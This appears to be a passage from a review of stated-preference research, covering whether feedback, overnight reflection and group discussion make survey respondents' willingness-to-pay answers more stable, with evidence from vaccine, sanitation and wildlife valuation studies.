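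Harsher feedback does remove preference reversals. Chu and Chu (1990) forced people whose choices and prices conflicted to make a cycle of trades that lost them money each time. According to Loomes and colleagues, people quickly stopped giving answers that the experimenters could exploit, and also avoided them with new bets. Cherry and Shogren (2007) later found similar effects when they only explained such losses with hypothetical examples. Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about everyday markets, where hardly anyone except a confidence trickster exploits people's inconsistencies so directly. It may be more relevant to surveys, since it suggests that an explanation can sometimes replace the experience of losing money. However, people can learn to make a choice and a price agree without learning which of the two was right.

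### Practice without feedback

Surveys can easily give people practice but can seldom show them the consequences of their answers. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Repeating the choices made the pattern less common only when people received feedback. A laboratory test with 62 participants found the same contrast in how people weigh probabilities, which they often distort, for instance by treating a small chance as larger than it is. Participants' weights moved significantly towards the true probabilities when they saw the result of each gamble straight after choosing, but not when they made repeated choices without seeing the result straight away.

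Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, found that people's choices can become more consistent without feedback. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four gambles, five times each. Participants who found a choice too difficult could put it off at a small expected cost. In the last round, the choices of 57.5% of participants fitted a single ranking of the gambles, nearly twice the share in the first round. The share whose choices fitted expected utility theory also nearly doubled, to 40%. Participants also decided faster. Those who became consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent.

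The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The menus gave the prizes in money and stated every probability, so participants may have become better at comparing gambles, which is institutional learning. Participants whose choices fit one ranking in the last round also may not have held that ranking since the first. A single unchanging ranking could explain all 75 decisions for only about a quarter of participants, and about half of these were indifferent between at least two of the gambles. Someone who likes two options equally may pick one today and the other next month without changing their mind. Some of the switching in the wind power survey may have been of this kind, and there is no reason to expect deliberation to remove it.

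Matthews and colleagues tested practice without feedback over a longer period by surveying visitors to the beaches of the Coromandel Peninsula in New Zealand. Respondents saw six possible futures for a beach, which combined erosion protection (nothing, restored dunes or a seawall) with houses or no houses on the headland. Each had its own yearly tax, up to $100. Respondents picked their favourite, then the best of those remaining, until they had ranked all six. They did this for several beaches, and the researchers chose one beach at random to ask about again after three and six months. Of the 1,059 people who took the first survey, 387 completed all three.

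| Surveys compared | Options ranked in the same place |
|---|---|
| First and second | 29% |
| First and third | 26% |
| Second and third | 28% |
| Random ranking | 17% |

The discovered preference hypothesis implies that agreement should be highest between the second and third surveys, and it was not. These figures are much lower than the 59% in the wind power survey, but ranking six options in exactly the same order again is far harder than picking the same one of three. Around half of respondents moved options by an average of one place or less. Respondents also favoured options towards the left of the screen, and this bias did not fade. The researchers' model fitted the choices about equally well each time, a further sign that choices became no less random.

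The amounts people would pay changed a lot. The average for restoring dunes went from $88 to $32 and then to $61, although each estimate was very imprecise. In every survey, people preferred dunes to a seawall and disliked the idea of houses on the headland. As with coherent arbitrariness, the comparisons were more stable than the amounts. The 180 people who had said at the start that they would probably or definitely make the same choice in real life gave steadier answers, and their preferences showed no significant change once the model allowed for differences in noise and in sensitivity to cost. The lack of a significant change may be partly because changes are harder to detect in a smaller group.

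These results are evidence against the idea that repetition alone reveals a stable preference, at least when people answer one question every three months. They are weaker evidence against Plott's hypothesis, since nobody saw a beach change as a result of their answer. Matthews and colleagues conclude that either the survey gave too little feedback for discovery or people constructed their preferences on the spot. Both explanations make it harder to use Plott's hypothesis to defend environmental surveys. If discovery requires feedback that takes decades to arrive, people may have underlying preferences about beaches and geese that surveys never measure.

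### Preferences that people never discover

Even when feedback is available, people may stop looking for it. Delaney and colleagues recruited 646 people online for a game in which they spent a small budget on fictional fruits and bread. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points that varied by player, and bread was worth 65 points to everyone. Players started with a rough guess at the value of each fruit and learned the true value by buying one. The game lasted ten or twenty rounds, and players earned real money for their points.

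Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points to a player, but she guesses 55. It looks ten points worse than bread, so she may keep choosing bread and never learn that she is wrong. If she guesses 75 and the true value is 55, she will buy the fruit once, learn its value and stop buying it. Players therefore correct guesses that are too high, but often not guesses that are too low. As Delaney and colleagues had expected, players came to undervalue the fruits on average. They reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds, then tried fewer new fruits. The earnings they lost by not knowing the fruits' values fell over time but never reached zero. Players with small budgets or short games left more fruits untried because they had less to gain from exploring.

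In an experiment by Delaney and colleagues, players' choices became stable even though the players had not discovered everything they liked. The researchers argue that economists are wrong to treat stability as a sign that people already know their preferences. Because they gave each player a set of values to discover, the experiment does not show that people have hidden values for things like geese.

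People's preferences may also still depend on which options are offered together, even after experience. Liu and Trueblood asked people to choose between counting jobs, such as three screens of 16 shapes or two screens of 24. In some parts of the experiment, people then had to do the job they chose. After people had experience of the work, adding a third option still changed how they chose between the original two. If they had a fixed value for each job, the third option should have made no difference. The effect was also the reverse of the usual finding, in which adding a slightly worse version of an option makes that option more popular. Liu and Trueblood think people had learned how much weight to put on the size and number of the screens, but still judged each job against the others on offer.

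Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for the discovered preference hypothesis mixed, although they list several experiments in which choices came closer to standards of rationality with experience. The experiments here suggest, more narrowly, that people often handle a task better with practice and that feedback can correct mistakes that leave them worse off. It is much less clear that people are moving towards a value that would have been the same under a different price rule or opening sum.

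### Discussion as a substitute for experience

A market stall or a deliberative poll offers little of what Plott's hypothesis requires. Participants answer a question once or twice, not for dozens of rounds, and leave without seeing the results of their answers. If they believe that officials will act on the result, one of his conditions holds. Discussion is best suited to institutional learning. An expert can explain how a tax would work, and another participant can point out that the household can't afford it. As a result, participants may give more stable answers, much as practice made people more consistent in the Bonn experiment, without learning anything about their tastes.

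To learn their tastes for an outcome they have not experienced, people have to imagine it or rely on others who have lived with it. Delaney and colleagues cite Kahneman and Snell's 1990 observation that people seem fairly good at predicting what they will like when the experience is familiar and immediate. They also cite work showing that people fail to foresee changes in their tastes and make systematic errors in forecasting their happiness. Reactions to an unfamiliar project that will take years to affect anyone are hard to predict. Ferreira and Gravel mention antidepressants as something people have to take before they can tell whether the drugs suit them. A panel of patients could describe the side effects to someone deciding whether to start, but she still could not know how well she would tolerate them.

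Lienhoop and Völker suggested in 2016 that group discussion and time to reflect might provide a kind of feedback and so help people discover their preferences more than repetition does. Matthews and colleagues report that Lienhoop and Völker did not detect a statistically significant increase in how far people adjusted their preferences.

Feedback from other people may also shape preferences, as prices can in an auction. Loomes and colleagues argued that shaping happens when preferences are imprecise, because people use the market price as a cue even when it tells them nothing about what the good is worth to them. A sum that another participant mentions in a discussion could have the same effect. Private answers, as in the market stall, reduce this risk, but someone could still name a figure in the discussion beforehand.

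Discussion could more plausibly replace the experience of losing money through inconsistent choices, since Cherry and Shogren got similar effects from hypothetical examples. A facilitator might notice that a participant has offered £20 for one goose reserve and £15 for two, and ask her about it. She would probably revise her offers. But whether she settled on £15 and £20 or on £60 and £80 could still depend on the first sum anyone mentioned.

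## Giving respondents time to think

Researchers can largely separate the effect of time from the effects of new information and group discussion by splitting an interview in two, with a night in between. Development economists began doing this in the 1990s, when they asked households in Nigeria, Ghana and the Philippines what they would pay for water and sanitation. People who sleep on the question usually offer less and often feel more certain of their answer. Hardly anyone has tested whether they would give the same answer a month later.

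### The protocol

Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*, describe the procedure in most detail for Kolkata, India. In 2004, they asked parents there what they would pay for improved cholera and typhoid vaccines that were not yet on sale. The interviewer described one of the vaccines, gave reasons for and against buying it, and handed over a card with four reminders: the family's income, its risk of catching the disease, the other treatments available, and how well the vaccine worked.

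Respondents in the comparison group heard a price straight away, which the researchers had picked at random from four prices between 10 and 500 rupees (about $0.22 to $11). They said whether they would buy the vaccine for themselves at that price and how many vaccines they would buy for their household. The other respondents heard no price that day. The interviewer asked them to think overnight about what the vaccine was worth to them, suggested that they talk it over at home, and left the card behind. The next day, the interviewer came back, asked the same questions, and also asked how long they had thought and whom they had consulted.

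In Beira, Mozambique, people had a night to think after learning the price. In Hue, Vietnam, they kept a set of choice cards and marked them at home. The market stall method also gives people time, with a week between meetings, but it adds group discussion.

In the drop-off protocol, the interviewer leaves the whole questionnaire with the respondent and returns later to collect it and answer questions. Cook and colleagues report that Subade tried this in 2007 in a survey about protecting a reef in the Philippines. People who filled in the questionnaire by themselves said they would pay about 50% less than people who answered an interviewer. Extra time may not be the only reason, since they also wrote down their answers with no interviewer in the room. The method works only with people who can read, and it lets them look ahead to later questions.

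### Water taps and sewers

In a 1992 study by Whittington and colleagues, interviewers in Anambra State, Nigeria, offered each household a price for a water supply, then a higher or lower one depending on the reply. Households given a night to think said they would pay about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for a private connection than the comparison group. Group interviews afterwards gave no sign that people had used the night to plan tactical answers. The comparison group could also change its answers overnight. According to Cook and colleagues, many people who got this chance in the early studies lowered their offers. Because this compares people with themselves, differences between the two groups can't explain the drop.

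In a 1999 study of sanitation in the Philippines, Lauria and colleagues found that giving respondents time to think removed starting-point bias, the pull of the first sum mentioned on people's answers. Brouwer found the same bias in his Dutch survey. The Philippine result is some of the best evidence that a night's thought can make answers depend less on passing circumstances, although the researchers did not ask the same people again later.

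*Household demand for improved sanitation services* (Lauria, Wright and colleagues, 1992), a report for the UNDP-World Bank Water and Sanitation Program, describes a much weaker result in Kumasi, Ghana. Some tenants had an extra day to consider what they would pay for an improved pit latrine, a flush toilet with a sewer, or a sewer connection for a toilet they already had. Their average offers for the latrine and the flush toilet barely differed from those of tenants who answered at once. They offered less for the sewer connection, but the strength of the effect varied with the statistical model, and one of six models showed no effect.

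Lauria and colleagues concluded that the similar averages increased confidence in the answers' reliability. That is reasonable for the group's average, but not necessarily for individuals' answers. A higher opening sum also raised the average offer for a latrine by about 67 cedis a month, or 13%, so the answers were open to outside influence. The researchers tested the effect of extra time only among tenants who already had a private water connection, so households without one might have reacted differently.

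### Vaccines in four countries

Cook and colleagues combined the Kolkata study with similar ones in Beira, Hue and Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. Together the four covered about 2,500 households.

| Place | Households | How people answered | Fall in what people would pay for their own vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkata, India | 559 | Yes or no to one price, then a list of prices | 12% to 41% |
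| Matlab, Bangladesh | 591 | Yes or no to one price | 35% to 68% |
| Beira, Mozambique | About 990 | A list of prices | About 30% |
| Hue, Vietnam | 400 | Six choice cards | 60% for typhoid, 105% for cholera |

The ranges reflect different vaccines, areas and methods of calculation. The fall of more than 100% comes from the model for Hue, which put the average value of the cholera vaccine at $1.90 among people who answered at once and slightly below zero among those given time to think. Cook and colleagues give an average fall of 41%, or 36% without the Hue cholera figure. The total that people would pay to vaccinate their whole household fell by 28% on average.

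Many of the individual comparisons are not statistically significant. In Kolkata and Matlab, Cook and colleagues compared the share of people who would buy a vaccine for themselves at 20 combinations of place, vaccine and price. The share was lower among people with time to think in 16 of the 20, but the difference was significant in only two, even at the lenient 10% level. Each comparison involved two groups of roughly 25 to 35 people, so only a very large difference would have been significant. For household purchases, 11 of 21 comparisons were significant. When the researchers combined the prices in statistical models that allowed for differences between households, the effect of time to think was significant in every model. The fall is convincing more because the results agree across the four places than because of any one comparison.

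The true effect may still be smaller than 40%. In Kolkata and Hue, the interviewers surveyed everyone who answered at once before starting on those given time to think, so that nobody would hear about the survey from neighbours. The two groups could therefore differ in other ways. In Hue, 26% of the people who answered at once had been to university, compared with 11% of the others, and more educated people generally offered more.

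In Beira, some of the people who were due to have a night to think marked their list of prices at the first interview, before that night. Their answers were already about 12% lower than the comparison group's, which overnight thinking can't have caused. Answers from people who marked the list at the second interview were 30% lower. The 12% difference was only weakly significant, but it suggests that some of the 30% may also have come from differences between the groups.

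### Whether choices fit together better

The Hue study also tested whether each person's choices were consistent, as Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007) describe in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*. Each card offered a cholera vaccine and a typhoid vaccine that differed in price, effectiveness and years of protection, and people could choose either or neither. Some vaccines appeared on more than one card, so the researchers could check for three kinds of contradiction. A person could choose a vaccine on one card but choose neither on another card that offered the same vaccine. They could choose a rival over a vaccine, then choose a more expensive but otherwise identical version of that vaccine over the rival. Or their choices could form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

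Of the 200 people who answered at once, 22 contradicted themselves, compared with 14 of the 200 who had a night to think. Only one person made circular choices. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test, or about 0.16 on a two-sided test). About half of the participants gave answers that could not reveal a contradiction, for example because they refused every vaccine. Excluding them, 22% of those who answered at once and 13% of those who had a night to think contradicted themselves (p = 0.05). The group with time to think was less educated, and more educated people contradicted themselves less often, so the comparison may understate the benefit of thinking.

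The researchers let the people who had answered at once keep their cards overnight and change their answers. The number who contradicted themselves fell from 22 to 18, so a few people seem to have corrected slips. But they did not become more reluctant to buy, as the number who refused every vaccine fell from 37 to 34. Among those who had a night to think before answering, 56 refused every vaccine. People may stick to an answer once they have given it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. Or the two groups may have differed from the start.

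People with time to think also put 47% to 74% more weight on price, depending on the model. They may have cared more about price, or their choices may have been less random. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. If choices had only become less random, the weight on the most effective vaccines should have grown in the same proportion, but it grew by only 6% to 19%. It seems more likely that people thought harder about price.

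A Swedish experiment found clearer signs that time to think makes choices less random. *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* (2020) reports on 613 people who chose which unexpected findings from a genetic test they would want to hear about. The researchers randomly gave some of them time to think, and 92% of that group used it, mostly to read the information and sometimes to talk to their family. The group given time made significantly more consistent choices. In the group without extra time, the model placed about a third of people in a class whose preferences were reversed on three of the four attributes. Both groups said they were very certain of their choices, so their certainty did not show which group chose more consistently.

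### Surer answers

In the vaccine studies, time to think often made people more certain of their answers. In Kolkata, 86% of those who had time to think about the cholera vaccine were very certain of their answer, compared with 68% of those who answered at once. There was no such difference for the typhoid vaccine. Time to think still lowered demand after the researchers excluded everyone who was unsure, so it must do more than make hesitant people say no.

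Svedsater (2007), in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, asked 111 students in London what they would give each year to a campaign to save the African elephant. They marked how sure they were of paying each of 11 sums, from £2 to £400. One group of 37 answered at once. A second answered after agreeing or disagreeing with seven statements about the campaign, which made no significant difference. The third had seven to ten days to think about the question and talk to friends before coming back to answer it.

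Students who answered at once and those who had a week gave similar average sums that they would definitely pay, £7.25 and £6.46 respectively. The average for sums that they were only 25% sure of paying fell from £53.89 to £29.66 with the extra time. The week mainly removed large sums that students might have paid but probably wouldn't.

Svedsater also calculated a range of uncertainty, from the sum that half of the students would definitely pay to the sum that half would definitely not pay. It ran from £5.40 to £199.50 among those who answered at once and from £3.90 to £102.70 among those who had a week. The second range was about half as wide in pounds, and Svedsater concluded that the students had become less ambivalent. But part of the narrowing occurred because the sums themselves were smaller. The top of the range was 37 times the bottom among those who answered at once and 26 times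 among those who had a week, a more modest change.

### Why a night's thought lowers answers

Cook and colleagues list seven reasons why time to think might change people's answers, and several may operate together. Some of them do not imply that people would give the same answer more often if asked again.

| Possible reason | Would it make repeated answers steadier? |
|---|---|
| People feel less pressure to please the interviewer | Not necessarily, since the pressure may be the same at every visit |
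| People remember other things they need to spend money on | Not necessarily, for a similar reason |
| People answer for the household and not just for themselves | Unclear, since it depends on who is consulted each time |
| People plan a tactical answer | No, since they could repeat a tactic without having a settled preference |
| People have enough attention to compare the options properly | Yes, by reducing slips |
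| People learn more about the good | Yes, if they remember what they learned |
| People discover what they prefer | Yes |

Suppose a friendly interviewer's visit adds $1 to the amount people say they would pay. Someone who would otherwise say $3 says $4 in both June and July. Removing the interviewer from the decision makes her answer more accurate but no steadier, because it was already the same both times. Researchers therefore can't treat the fall in willingness to pay as evidence of greater stability until they know what caused it.

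Cook and colleagues have some evidence on why a night to think changed people's answers about vaccines. Tactical answering is an unlikely explanation, since people who want a new vaccine to reach the shops have a reason to exaggerate what they would pay. Outside information is also an unlikely explanation, since only 3% of those asked had used any. Most people (69%) had talked to someone in their household, but people who had talked to others tended, if anything, to want more vaccines. The effect of a night to think was generally larger when the researchers left these people out. This is weak evidence about what discussion does, however, because people chose whether to talk.

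The median person spent only 20 minutes thinking. Among people given the night to think, those who thought longer did not offer significantly less. This fits best with the first two explanations, which depend only on the interviewer leaving and the excitement of the visit fading. But reported minutes are a crude measure of thought, so people may still have learned something about their preferences.

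### Whether the lower answers are more accurate

People often say they would pay more than they actually do, so Cook and colleagues suspect that answers given after a night's thought are closer to the truth. They could not test this because they had no vaccine to sell. A study near Durban, South Africa, compared such answers with what people later did, and the result was discouraging.

The municipality had installed toilets that keep urine separate and, to get more people to use them, considered paying households to carry the urine to a collection point. *Effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment* describes a survey of 803 households that asked which combinations of walking, payment and delivery they would accept. The researchers gave 177 of them 24 hours with the choice cards. For a weekly delivery of 20 litres, a 30-minute walk and payment in cash, the average household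 would do the work for 1.71 rand if it answered at once and 0.24 rand if it had time to think. The lower figure is perhaps surprising, since a day's thought might have reminded people how unpleasant the job was.

The researchers then ran the programme with 145 households in one of the areas. Nobody took part for 5 rand, although the walk usually took less than 30 minutes. At 10 rand, 48% delivered urine at least once, and at 20 rand, 74% did. The two survey estimates did not differ significantly, and both were far too low. The 5 rand offer lasted only a month and the higher offers four months each, which may explain some of the difference in participation but hardly all of it.

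Time to think improved the choices in one way. A longer walk significantly reduced the job's appeal to people who had a day to consider it, but not to those who answered at once. Thinking seems to have made people weigh something they might have overlooked, as with the two groups in Kolkata and Hue, but it did not bring their stated price closer to the real one.

### Asking again

Cook and colleagues review both retests and time-to-think studies, but describe none in which researchers gave people time to think and asked them the same question again weeks later, nor did they do this in their own four studies. Svedsater asked each student for only one set of answers, although he argued that meaningful attitudes should produce consistent answers over time. The overnight revisions in Nigeria and Hue came closest, but the people who revised had first answered without time to think, and nobody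 asked them a third time.

Many retests of stated preferences used postal surveys, which let respondents take as long as they liked over each answer. Cook and colleagues report that most of these found stable values, as did the few retests that used in-person interviews. Jones-Lee and colleagues found no significant change after a month in a 1985 survey about safety. In Bangladesh, 80% of people contacted six months after an interview about flood protection said they would answer in the same way, which is weaker evidence than giving the same answer again. The studies covered different topics in different countries, so comparing them can't show whether extra time helped.

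Interviewing both groups in Kolkata again a month later, with the same price and card, would have been a direct test of stability. Dropout need not have prevented this, since almost everyone in the four vaccine studies completed the second interview. Cost and safety are harder problems. In one Kolkata slum, the researchers gave up on overnight interviews because of safety worries and a riot. Online panels make it cheaper to return to people, but in 2011 Cook and colleagues knew of no internet survey that had examined reflection.

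Such a test would have to allow for the fall in the sums people offer. If thinking overnight led everyone to name 60% of what they would have said, a $1 change between visits would shrink to 60 cents, but the correlation between visits would stay the same and nobody's answers would be steadier in proportion to their size. Researchers could avoid mistaking this for greater stability by comparing percentage changes, or by checking how often people switch between yes and no at prices where both groups are equally divided.

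## Willingness to pay after group discussion

In a market stall, people have a week to think and also hear other people's questions, facts and opinions. According to *Deliberately vague or vaguely deliberative* (Wanek, Bartkowski and colleagues, 2023), researchers combine discussion with money values for two reasons. Some want participants to form informed and stable preferences of their own, while others want them to look past their own interests to what is good for society. Only the first group explicitly aims for stability, and these researchers usually ask each participant for a private sum. Most of their studies test whether discussion changes the average sum, and few test whether each person's sum becomes more stable.

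### The geese in groups

For their study of wild geese, MacMillan and colleagues interviewed 251 people at home and recruited 52 others to eight market stall groups, using the same quotas for age, income and sex. The interviewers used four versions of the payment card and the groups used only one, so the researchers compared the groups with the 51 interviewees who answered on that card. From each card they took the largest sum the person would definitely pay each year and the largest they would probably pay.

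| | Interviews | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| Average they would definitely pay | £15.29 | £3.67 | £4.49 |
| Average they would probably pay | £23.02 | £12.83 | £8.79 |
| Replies marked "definitely", for or against | 75% | 55% | 64% |

Interviewees offered more than three times as much as people at the second meeting. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is much less certain. The three highest sums on the card were £33, £108 and £220, so a single interviewee who would definitely pay £220 would add £4.31 to the interview average, nearly as much as the average from the second meeting. Based on the published standard error, the true interview average could be anywhere from about £6 to £25.

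MacMillan and colleagues could not say which average was closer to what people would actually pay. They point out that people in earlier studies said they would pay between two and ten times what they actually paid, so the lower figure may be closer. But that argument would favour any procedure that lowers answers, whether or not the procedure is sound.

The interviewees also seemed the most certain, even though they had only a few minutes to think. One of them later admitted to avoiding the "not sure" replies out of fear that they would make the interview longer. People in the groups wrote their answers in private, so they had less reason to hide their doubts.

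Between the two meetings, the average amount people said they would definitely pay rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance. The average amount they said they would probably pay fell by almost a third, which was statistically significant. Svedsater's students, who had a week to think about elephants, also kept the amounts they were sure of about the same and lowered the ones they were unsure of.

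### One week apart

The average changed little, but between the meetings 37% of participants changed the largest sum they would definitely pay, with 20% raising it and 17% lowering it. The correlation between participants' two answers was 0.59.

The goose figure is no better than the 0.50 to 0.70 that Jorgensen found in most sound retests of ordinary surveys. MacMillan and colleagues cite two retests that involved no group discussion, one after two weeks and one after nine months, and these gave the same range. But the goose figure is not strictly comparable with these results, for several reasons.

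An ordinary retest tries to keep everything the same between the two answers, whereas the market stall encouraged people to reconsider. One man lowered his offer after watching a programme about endangered tigers in India, which he decided mattered more to him and his family than geese. Others went to the library or visited a bird reserve, and several talked to their children, who tended to be keener on geese than their parents. Such changes of mind lower the correlation even if people's answers contain little random error. The short gap raises it, because people can remember what they wrote a week ago better than what they said nine months ago.

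A correlation also falls when people differ less from one another, as the people in the groups did. Calculated from the standard errors, the standard deviation of the sums people would definitely pay was about £6 at the first meeting and £9 at the second, compared with £34 in the interviews. It therefore helps to compare the changes in pounds. The standard deviation of the change in a person's answer between the meetings was about £7. The interviewees answered only once, but if their answers had a typical retest correlation of 0.60, the equivalent figure would be about £31. However, the market stall offers were also smaller. The standard deviation of the change was 1.7 times the average offer in the market stall and 2.0 times in the interviews. On these rough figures, discussion did little to make people steadier in proportion to what they offered.

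The study had no comparison group that answered the same question twice, a week apart, without any meetings. We therefore can't tell how many of the 37% changed their answer because they had learned something and how many would have changed it anyway.

### Answers that are easier to explain

MacMillan and colleagues put more weight on another test, which was how well a statistical model could predict what people would pay from their income, household size, attitudes and membership of environmental organisations. The model accounted for 37% of the variation in answers from the second meeting and 17% of the variation in the interviews (both adjusted for the number of predictors). Researchers in this field treat predictable answers as a sign of validity, since arbitrary answers would not follow any pattern.

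It is tempting to conclude that discussion removed random error. Random error does weaken the fit of a model, because no fact about a person can predict it. If the predictors explain a share *k* of the true differences between people, then:

share of variation explained = *k* × reliability

If discussion had only reduced the error, *k* would be the same in both samples, and the interviews would be 17/37 as reliable as the market stall, or less than half. Even if the market stall answers contained no error, the interviews' reliability would be about 0.47, which is below the usual range. If the market stall's reliability was 0.59, the interviews' would be about 0.28. Discussion may well have reduced the error somewhat, but it probably also tied the answers more closely to people's circumstances. For example, household size predicted offers at the second meeting but not in the interviews. People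 who talk to their children about geese for a week may come to offer more if they have more children. With about 50 people in each sample, chance could also account for part of the gap.

The only significant predictor in the published model for the interviews was the priority that people gave to wildlife, scored from 1 (very high) to 5 (very low). Its coefficient is positive, which means that people who gave wildlife a lower priority offered to pay more. This may be a misprint, because MacMillan and colleagues say that all the relationships were in the expected direction. If it isn't, the interviews were worse than the 17% suggests.

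### Five more wildlife projects

Philip and MacMillan (2005), in *Exploring Values, Context and Perceptions in Contingent Valuation Studies*, used a shorter version of the market stall method to value several wildlife projects in Scotland, including killing American mink, moving hedgehogs off islands where they eat the eggs of rare birds, and bringing back the beaver. Seventy-one people in nine groups discussed the projects and filled in payment cards. A week later, each group's moderator telephoned its members and asked the questions again.

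Average willingness to pay was again more stable than individual answers. About a third of the participants changed their minds about whether to support at least one project. Many also changed the sum they would pay, but as many raised it as lowered it. The average for the beaver project went from £22.10 to £24.22 a year, and the average for increasing the numbers of capercaillie, a large grouse, went from £28.54 to £28.00. The largest change was a 27% rise in the average for the mink project, and even that was not statistically significant.

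The share of "not sure" replies fell for every project. For moving the hedgehogs, it fell from 47% to 19%, and most of the people who made up their minds decided against it. Philip and MacMillan conclude that a week to think made people more confident and their second answers more valid. Participants' comments and diaries support this conclusion to some extent. However, people wrote their first answers on paper and gave their second answers by telephone to someone they had met. Some may have avoided "not sure" for fear of a longer conversation, as the goose interviewee did. Philip and MacMillan suggest that future studies could have people answer the second time on paper, in private, and after a longer gap.

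The participants' explanations also show why a stable answer may not measure what economists want. Most supporters of a project weighed how much they liked it against what they could afford, but some thought about what the project would cost to run, or about what they usually gave to charity or paid in membership fees. Someone who always offers the price of a charity subscription will answer consistently, but we can learn little from those answers about how much that person values hedgehogs.

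### Higher offers in Iceland and Colombia

In a study in Iceland, people gave higher sums after group discussion than in interviews. Lienhoop and MacMillan (2007), in *Contingent Valuation*, asked people about plans for three hydroelectric schemes in a wilderness area. Those who expected to lose from the schemes said how much compensation they would need, through lower household bills. Those who expected to gain, for instance from new roads into the area, said how much more they would pay. Fifty-three people answered after attending one of six group meetings, and 62 answered in interviews at an airport or in public parks.

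The average payment was about €243 in the groups and €73 in the interviews. The average compensation was about €8,900 in the groups and €980 in the interviews, but a few very large demands caused most of that difference. The median demand was about €570 in the groups and €290 in the interviews. Across both samples, only 31 people named a payment and 49 named compensation. The difference in payments was significant at the 5% level, and the difference in compensation only at the 10% level.

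The researchers also recorded signs of disengagement, such as leafing through the information folder or wanting to finish quickly. They classed three of the 53 group members and 29 of the 62 interviewees as disengaged. More than a third of interviewees felt they had too much information to take in, but nobody in the groups did. A model of the compensation answers explained 53% of the variation in the groups and 3% in the interviews, although it was based on 22 and 24 people respectively. The researchers found no significant model for the payments.

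Lienhoop and MacMillan tried to vary only the discussion, which would have made this a cleaner comparison than the goose study. They gave both samples the same information, but group members received €20 to €25 and came to a university for a meeting, whereas interviewees were often waiting for a plane. The researchers counted feeling short of time as a kind of disengagement, so the count partly reflects where the interviews took place. They also ran the meetings and interviews themselves, so they knew which format they were judging.

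Vargas and Díaz (2017), in *Going along with the crowd?*, asked fishers on the Meta River in Colombia about a plan to dredge the river so that boats could use it all year. The fishers said how much they would add to their electricity bill to restore the fish habitat that the dredging would damage. The average was $6.09 among the 55 who discussed the plan in six groups and $3.23 among the 100 who answered an interviewer alone.

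After answering, the Colombian groups had another discussion, and the facilitator asked whether anyone wanted to change their answer. Only four people did. This is a much smaller share than the 37% who changed in the goose study, but the two figures measure different things. The fishers had to choose to revise an answer they had written down shortly before, whereas the goose participants filled in a new card after a week of talking to their families and reading about geese.

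### Why discussion moves sums in different directions

| What people valued | People in groups | Compared with | Willingness to pay after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild geese, Scotland | 52 | Interviews | Lower |
| Five wildlife projects, Scotland | 71 | Their own answers a week earlier | No significant change |
| Benefits of hydro schemes, Iceland | 53 | Interviews | Higher |
| Fish habitat, Colombia | 55 | Interviews | Higher |

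Other results are just as mixed. Vargas and Díaz list three studies in which deliberation had no significant effect on money values and two in which people came to value some features of a project more and others less. They also cite a study in the Solomon Islands in which participants became reluctant to trade the environment for money at all. Some theorists had predicted that discussion would raise willingness to pay, and others that it would lower it.

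One explanation is that discussion matters most when people know little about the subject. MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop (2006), in *Contingent Valuation*, tested this by asking people several times how much they would pay for the return of the red kite, a bird of prey, and for wind power, which they expected people to know more about. The average for red kites changed significantly between the first and last rounds, but the average for wind power did not. They conclude that a single survey may be enough for familiar goods but not for rare species. This supports the idea that people often lack a formed preference about unfamiliar things. However, individual answers about wind power may have changed even though the average did not, and two goods that differ in many ways are weak evidence for a general rule.

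Familiarity could explain how much people's willingness to pay changes after discussion, but it doesn't easily explain the direction of the change. Lienhoop and MacMillan suggest that people in the goose study knew the birds and were confident in their answers, whereas the Icelandic interviewees knew little about hydro schemes and so answered cautiously. But in the goose study, MacMillan had argued that interviews were a poor way to value geese because the subject was unfamiliar. Lienhoop and MacMillan offered their explanation after seeing the result, and they could have adapted it to fit the opposite result.

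A more promising explanation is that the direction of the change depends on what people learn. A week of thinking about geese reminded some Scottish participants of other causes and bills, which would lower their offers, much as a night to think usually lowered people's offers for vaccines. The Colombian fishers heard in detail how dredging could damage the fishing they lived on, which would raise theirs. If this explanation is right, there is no reason to expect discussion, or reading, to raise or lower offers in general.

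The form of the question probably matters too. In Scotland, people could offer no more than £220 and had to find the money themselves. In Iceland, people who wanted compensation could name any sum, and their household budgets didn't limit what they could ask for. The interviews in Scotland may also have inflated the offers, because people gave their answers aloud to a stranger. That can't be the full explanation, since fishers in Colombia also answered an interviewer and still offered less than the groups.

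Group discussion may also change what participants think they are being asked. One person in the goose study gave an amount that would be fair for everyone to pay, rather than the most he or she would pay. In *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice*, Spash (2007) reviewed early studies and argued that their results had begun to reflect different kinds of value. If some people switch from stating what a thing is worth to them to stating what society ought to spend, their amounts could rise or fall.

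Finally, some of the differences may be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group sample and a few very large answers, the average can easily come out much too high or too low.

### Whether groups pull answers together

A participant may offer £5 because she thinks geese are worth £5 or because someone else in the room mentioned that sum. If group members influence each other this way, their offers will be closer to each other than to offers from other groups. MacMillan and colleagues tested for this and found no significant relation between a person's group and their offer, but with only eight groups of four to eight people, they could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

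Vargas and Díaz tested more carefully whether discussion makes people conform. They shuffled the fishers who had answered alone into artificial groups of the same number and size as the real ones, and repeated this three times. If discussion had made people conform, the sums within a real group should be closer together than those within an artificial one, but they found no significant difference. The discussion format might also have led all the groups to the same figure, so they compared how widely the group averages were spread, and again found no significant difference.

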